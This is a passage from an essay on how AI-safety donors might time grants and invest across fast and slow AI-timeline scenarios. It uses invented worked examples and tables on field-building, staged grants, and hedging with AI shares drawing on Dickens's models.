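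How useful today's grants remain depends on why AI is late. After a pause, companies would probably still be using similar models, so most safety techniques would still apply. If AI is late because present methods have failed, people's skills would stay useful longer than their techniques. After a crash, even the people may have left.

A field that works only on urgent problems may also stop training newcomers. In the earlier made-up example, where the number of supervisors doubles every four years, a five-year break from training would permanently leave the field with about 42% of the supervisors it would otherwise have had, even if its research transferred perfectly. Supporters of short-timelines work don't necessarily want less field-building. Greenblatt, for example, wrote in an older post that donors were underfunding retreats and other ways of building the wider longtermist community,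 and blamed this partly on mistakes by Open Philanthropy.

### When a two-year delay pays

The same newsletter post compares starting an entry-level policy job in January 2027 with first taking a two-year master's degree, which would make the person 40% more effective in each working year until the end of 2036. If AI arrives at the end of 2033, both choices have the same total effect, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness.

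tlevin then replaces the single date with Greenblatt's estimate of when the important decisions about AI will happen, The student misses roughly the 15% that falls before 2029 and gains 40% of the 45% that falls from 2029 to 2036, or 18%, so the degree wins narrowly. With tlevin's multiplier of three for early work, the student's loss triples and the job wins easily. On these figures any multiplier above 1.2 is enough to make the job the better choice.

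A donor's choice is similar, except that money can wait. Suppose a donor has $10 million and three options:

- **Policy project.** A team spends two years preparing rules for testing AI models.
- **Training programme.** It takes seven years to turn newcomers into independent researchers.
- **Reserve.** The donor waits two years. If AI is clearly about to arrive, the money pays for a rushed two-year project. Otherwise it pays for the training programme, which then finishes in year nine.

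AI could arrive in year four, nine or sixteen. The figures in the table are invented and show reductions in the risk of catastrophe, in hundredths of a percentage point.

| Option | AI arrives in year 4 | Year 9 | Year 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy project now | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Training programme now | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Reserve | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The policy project loses value over time because somebody else would eventually have done the work. Trainees would have two years to work if AI arrives in year nine and nine years if it arrives in year sixteen, but the field would be much more crowded in the second case. The reserve is useless if AI arrives in year nine, because a programme funded from it would start too late for its trainees to contribute.

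Suppose the donor's chance of arrival in year four is f, and a quarter of the remaining probability falls on year nine and three-quarters on year sixteen, roughly as in Ord's forecast. For a donor who shares Ord's one-in-five chance of a fast world, the training programme is worth

0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.8

| Option | f = 20% | f = 40% | f = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy project now | 2.20 | 3.15 | 5.05 |
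| Training programme now | 3.80 | 2.85 | 0.95 |
| Reserve | 3.20 | 3.40 | 3.80 |

The training programme is best if f is below about 30%, the reserve from there to about 47%, and the policy project above that. Greenblatt estimates a 50% chance that AI companies will fully automate their research within five years, a milestone that may come before transformative AI. He and Ord could agree on every figure in the first table and still choose different grants.

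The ranking also depends on how many trainees would have joined the field anyway. The table assumes that none would have. For the donor with f = 20%, the policy project becomes the best option if more than about 42% of trainees would have joined anyway. Nobody knows this share, so even a donor who is confident that AI is far away can't be confident that training is the better grant.

The case for the reserve assumes that after two years the donor can tell for certain whether AI is about to arrive. A donor who is sometimes wrong will sometimes fund the training programme just before AI arrives, or a rushed project when AI is still far off. If a rushed project is worth as much as the policy project when AI is far off, the donor with f = 40% has to be right about nine times in ten for the reserve to beat funding the policy project now. That accuracy would be hard to reach, given how much expert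 opinion moved within 2026. A foundation that can approve a grant in days loses much less by waiting than one that needs months.

A staged grant can avoid much of this trade-off. The donor starts the training programme now with $3 million for the first two years, and decides how to spend the other $7 million once the pace of AI is clearer. If AI is about to arrive, the $7 million pays for a smaller rushed project, worth 2.8 if its value is proportional to its cost. Otherwise it pays for the remaining five years of training. The staged grant is worth 4.36 at f = 20% and 3.97 at f = 40%, and it is the best of the four options at both values and until f reaches about 52%.

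Staging makes it harder to hire good staff, because a programme can promise only two years of funding. It also depends on the donor interpreting the signs correctly, though a mistake does less harm than with the reserve, since the training has already started. Still, some of the field's largest recent grants last only two or three years.

### One donor or the whole field

A small donor can put everything into whichever option looks best, but the largest funders have to spread their money because each extra dollar spent on the same kind of work does less good. Ord suggests that people and organisations specialise, as long as somebody covers each plausible arrival date of advanced AI.

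How the field should divide its money depends on what later donors will do. Suppose today's donors have $5 billion, and others will add $15 billion for slow-world work if AI comes late. Let x be the amount, in billions, that today's donors spend on a fast world. If a fast world has a 20% chance, success is worth the same in both worlds and returns are logarithmic, today's donors should choose x to maximise

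0.2 × ln(x) + 0.8 × ln(5 − x + 15)

The best x is 4, meaning four-fifths of today's money should go to the fast world, even though the slow world is four times as likely, because later donors can't help in the fast one. But if each dollar spent now on the slow world produces three dollars' worth of work through field-building, the best x falls to 2, and most of today's money should go to the slow world.

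People disagree about how the field divides its effort now. Ord thinks people who work on AI risk already hedge strongly against early AI and may even be betting on it. tlevin suspects the division is close to right. One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Forethought's essay thinks the field hedges badly, because it does too much alignment research and too little to delay AI. The reader also complains that researchers who work on problems other than alignment hardly ever ask how anyone would solve them if AI came soon.

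Delaney suggests measuring how much effort goes to each timeline, which would help settle this. A large foundation could do it fairly easily by recording, for every grant, the earliest arrival date at which the work would still be useful. If most of the money, or hardly any of it, turned out to fund work that is useful only if AI arrives after 2035, the next grant would be easier to choose.

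## Investing when money is worth more in one world

A donor who keeps a reserve for quick projects, or who stages a grant over several years, has to invest the rest of the money in the meantime. If a dollar does more good in one world than in another, the investment with the highest expected return isn't always the best one. A profit counts for more in the world where donations achieve more, so the donor should add up over worlds:

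value of an asset = Σ p × R × m

This is the earlier p × m with one new factor, R, which is what a dollar in the asset becomes in each world.

Suppose a donor thinks a fast world is 40% likely and a slow one 60% likely. The donor is choosing between an index fund that holds the whole stock market and shares in companies whose profits depend on AI. The returns are made up.

| | AI shares | Index fund |
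|---|---|---|
| One dollar becomes, in the fast world | 3 | 1.5 |
| One dollar becomes, in the slow world | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Expected return | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Score if money is worth twice as much in the slow world | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Score if money is worth twice as much in the fast world | 2.7 | 2.1 |

The 1.8, for example, is 0.4 × 3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 2. The two assets have the same expected return, but a donor who thinks money does more good in the slow world expects to do a third more good with the index fund than with AI shares. A donor who thinks the opposite expects to do over a quarter more good with AI shares.

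A high enough return in the fast world can outweigh a dollar being worth more in the slow one. If AI shares returned 4 times the money in the fast world, they would be the better choice unless a dollar was worth more than about 1.7 times as much in the slow world.

### Hedging, leveraging and the price of a hedge

*Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2019) introduced the term "mission hedging" for a foundation's strategy of investing extra money in companies it objects to, so that it has more to spend when the need is greatest. *A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'* (Hillebrandt, 2018) gives the example of a climate foundation that buys fossil-fuel shares. If the world burns more oil, the shares go up and the foundation has more money to spend on climate work.

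*Mission correlation, more than just hedging* distinguishes two kinds of investment that pay off in the worlds where money does more good. Hedging makes the total amount of good in the world less volatile, and "mission leveraging" makes it more volatile. A donor who thinks fast worlds are more dangerous and need money most would hedge by holding AI shares. A donor who thinks slow worlds are safer, but that money does more there, should hold assets that do well in slow worlds, which is mission leveraging because it makes the better worlds even better.

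Hedges also cost more when other people want them. In a model by Chen (2026), investors buy AI shares to protect themselves against AI displacing their consumption, which pushes up the price. AI generated the paper, apart from a mostly human-written preface, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. If AI shares in the example cost 10% more, money would have to be worth about 1.3 times as much in the fast world for the shares to beat the index fund.

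### Dickens's 2022 portfolio

Michael Dickens tested this idea for AI in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*. In his model, a donor sells part of an old holding, such as shares in a single technology company, and puts the proceeds into either a conventional diversified portfolio or a hedge of AI shares. He assumes that money is worth more when AI progress is faster, the assumption most favourable to hedging.

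The hedge does better if AI progress is volatile and AI shares follow it closely. Dickens used industry revenues, benchmark scores and forecasts to estimate the volatility at between 4% and 20% a year. The link with share prices was weak. Across American industries from 1973 to 2013, the correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns was 0.21, where 1 would mean they always moved together. After he subtracted the movement of the whole market, it was 0.04. Chip shares had a correlation of 0.17 with AI benchmark scores, barely above the 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. He thought a carefully built hedge might reach a correlation of 0.5 at best.

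| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation at which AI shares beat a global portfolio of shares and bonds |
|---|---|
| 20% a year | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Under 10% | No plausible correlation |

AI shares did worse still against a portfolio tilted towards cheap shares and recent winners, which Dickens expects to beat the market. They fell short of that portfolio even with optimistic inputs.

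These results depend heavily on borrowing. Dickens assumed that donors could borrow to raise the volatility of the conventional portfolio to 30%, about twice that of the global stock market. This gave the portfolio an expected return of 12% a year, against 7% for AI shares, so AI shares had to beat their own average by five percentage points to match it. Few foundations would accept that much risk. By Dickens's figures, a well-diversified portfolio at 30% volatility would have lost about 85% of its value in the Great Depression. He thinks that donors who can't borrow should probably put their next dollar into the hedge. But a simple version of the model put nothing into the hedge when donors could borrow as much as they owned.

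Dickens was 70% confident that safety donors shouldn't move their next dollar into a hedge. In his model, AI shares usually did worse than the alternative, even though the model assumed that money is worth more when AI progress is fast. The gap would be larger for a donor who thinks money does more when progress is slow.

### Money that grows for longer

Slow progress also gives invested money longer to grow. At 5% a year after inflation, $1 becomes $1.22 in four years and $2.08 in fifteen. If all safety money grew at that rate and donors spent it when AI arrived, they would have 1.7 times as much after fifteen years as after four, so money would be less scarce.

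But each donor would also have 1.7 times as many dollars. Under the 1/x rule, the two effects cancel, and a dollar invested today does the same good in either world. If returns fall more steeply, as 1/x², the dollar does about 0.6 times as much good in the slow world. If they fall more slowly, as 1/√x, which may be the case in a young field, it does 1.3 times as much. Longer growth therefore isn't a strong reason to favor either world unless returns fall steeply or the investments grow very fast. With 20% annual growth and 1/x² returns, an invested dollar would do about an eighth as much good in the slow world.

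Dickens built this growth into a second model, called "compound until AGI". In it, money grows until transformative AI arrives on an uncertain date, and each additional dollar adds less to the chance of solving the alignment problem. He found no plausible inputs for which the next dollar should go into AI shares. The shares would have needed a volatility of about 300% to beat the conventional portfolio.

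A likely reason is that a higher return is worth more the longer it lasts. After four years, a portfolio that earns 12% a year has 20% more money than one that earns 7%, but after fifteen years it has almost twice as much. AI shares earn their extra return in fast worlds, where it has the least time to build up.

The growth matters only for money that the donor hasn't yet given away. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) calculates how much to give each year for a donor who wants to give an equal amount each year until AI arrives. A donor who thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in ten should spread half the money over five years and half over ten, which means giving 15% of the starting sum each year for five years and then 5% a year. With a median of seven years and a wider spread of dates, the donor should, under the model, give about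 20% in the first year and less each year after that. The model leaves out investment returns, which would matter little at the 5% he assumes.

### What AI shares have done since

AI shares have done far better since 2022 than Dickens assumed. A reader of *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* calculated that someone who bought Nvidia shares in January 2021 and borrowed to double the stake had since made about 40 times their money, though the reader admitted that the example was cherry-picked. AI companies' revenues also grew much faster in 2025 than some forecasters had expected. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion earlier this year, according to *Most donors get risk wrong* (Lewars, 2026), and at $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading in November.

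In 2022, Dickens had few pure AI companies to choose from, and AI progress hardly affected the share price of a giant such as Google. Donors can now buy Anthropic shares, which should follow AI progress more closely than chip shares did, though after a few weeks of trading it is too early to tell by how much.

AI progress also looks more volatile. Dickens measures the rate of progress as the inverse of the forecast number of years left. Metaculus's median date for AGI has moved from 2040 to 2032 since late 2022, so AGI looked about six years away this July instead of fourteen, which more than doubles the rate. A change that large would be about a two-standard-deviation surprise if volatility were 20% a year, and nearly impossible at 4%. A single jump is a small sample, but it suggests that volatility is nearer the top of his range, which strengthens the case for hedging.

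High past returns are a poor reason to expect more. A reader of Dickens's 2026 post thought it reasonable to expect specialist AI funds to return 50% to 100% a year. They argued that AI, robotics and chips might be 3% of the world's capital now and most of it after an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, so their owners would make about 30 times their money. But companies issue new shares to pay for new factories and data centres, so today's shareholders won't own all of that growth. Dickens replied that if everyone can see that an investment did well, the price probably already reflects it, and that shares that beat the market for three to five years have tended to lag afterwards.

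Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson are much more optimistic. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a July podcast episode, they suggest that donors could plausibly make 10 to 100 times their money and that the market hasn't priced this in. If they are even slightly right, the hedging question hardly matters, because buying AI shares for profit would make sense for many donors who think money does more in slow worlds. In Dickens's 2022 model, AI shares needed to beat the stock market by only one percentage point a year to be better than the global portfolio, even with fairly unfavourable inputs.

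### When most donors own the same shares

Dickens also assumed that almost nobody was hedging against AI progress. The largest new fortunes are now nearly all in AI shares, so fast AI progress could make most big safety donors richer at the same time.

*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), by Carol N, gives the example of a donor with $1 billion, who might provide half of all the philanthropic money by giving it this year. If the donor instead waits until the investment has grown tenfold, the $100 billion a year that other donors are expected to give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, and the donor's $10 billion will be 1% of that. Even with Nan Ransohoff's lower figure of $37 billion a year, the share would fall to under 3%.

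In the example at the start of this section, suppose that all safety money is in AI shares and the 1/x rule holds. In the fast world everybody's money triples, so a dollar does a third as much good. In the slow world everybody's money halves, so a dollar does twice as much. AI shares then score 0.4 × 3 × ⅓ + 0.6 × 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the index fund scores 2, so a small donor who switched to the index fund would do twice as much good. Staying in AI shares would be right only if, at the same total spending, a dollar did more than six times as much good in the fast world as in the slow one.

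The field as a whole shouldn't sell all its AI shares, however. If a dollar does twice as much good in the fast world as in the slow one when spending is equal, the best mix for the whole field in this example is 43% AI shares and 57% index fund. If it does three times as much, the best mix is two-thirds AI shares. If it does no more good in the fast world, the field should hold no AI shares beyond those in the index.

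Lewars, who advises large donors, argues on practical grounds for selling some shares. Chip and AI hardware shares lost more than $1 trillion in value in July. After a crash, only donors who had diversified would still have much to give. Holding shares in a single company is also risky. Lewars cites a study of about 26,000 American shares since 1926, in which most did worse than short-term government debt and the most common result was a total loss. Even so, holding on has paid off so far, and when Anthropic let its staff sell some of their shares in April, buyers wanted more than staff sold.

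### What the fast-world view has to assume

Some people think money for AI safety is worth most in worlds where AI progress is fast, because those worlds are more neglected and more dangerous. For them, AI shares are the natural investment only if several further assumptions also hold.

Investment gains help only if donors can spend them in time. If donors can usefully spend only a fraction s of their gains before AI arrives, a dollar that would be worth twice as much in the fast world is worth only 2s times as much. In the original example, AI shares beat the index fund only if s is more than half. Dickens notes that hedging works only if takeoff is slow and AI shares jump well before AGI. Forethought's podcast argues that AGI isn't a hard deadline and that donors should do most of their spending during the intelligence explosion. Cook guesses that capital probably won't be useful after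 superintelligence. A donor who agrees with Cook and expects AI soon could simply give the money away now instead of hedging. *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026) describes its author doing this by drawing down savings and ending retirement contributions.

AI shares also have to pay off in the fast worlds that go badly. *Does EA’s funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* argues that they may instead rise if AGI goes smoothly and collapse if it doesn't. Suppose the fast world in the example has two equally likely versions. If AI goes smoothly, AI shares return 5 times the money and a dollar is worth 1. If it goes badly, they return 1 times the money and a dollar is worth 3. The average return is still 3 and the average value of a dollar is still 2, but AI shares now score 1.9 and the index fund 2.1. The post also gives the counterargument that AI shares are most likely to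 fall because AI turns out less powerful than people expected.

Buying AI shares could also help the companies that donors are worried about. Dickens found little agreement about the size of this effect. One analysis suggested that selling a company's shares is a somewhat effective way to hold it back, while an unpublished calculation found a negligible effect.

Finally, a donor has to decide which slow worlds are likely. The next table uses the earlier, made-up estimates of what an extra dollar is worth in a fast world and in the three kinds of slow world.

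| World | Probability | AI shares return | Index fund returns | Value of a dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40% | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Slow because AI is hard | 20% | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Slow because of deliberate restraint | 20% | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.07 |
| Slow because of a bust | 20% | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

AI shares score 1.33 and the index fund 1.16, which narrowly favors the fast-world view. The index fund scores higher if the chance of a bust is above about 31%, with the other two slow worlds equally likely. But *AI stocks could crash* warns that other shares would probably fall at the same time, so a bust is also when the index fund is least likely to earn its 1.5. A donor who is mainly worried about a bust should therefore hold some of the money in government bonds or cash.
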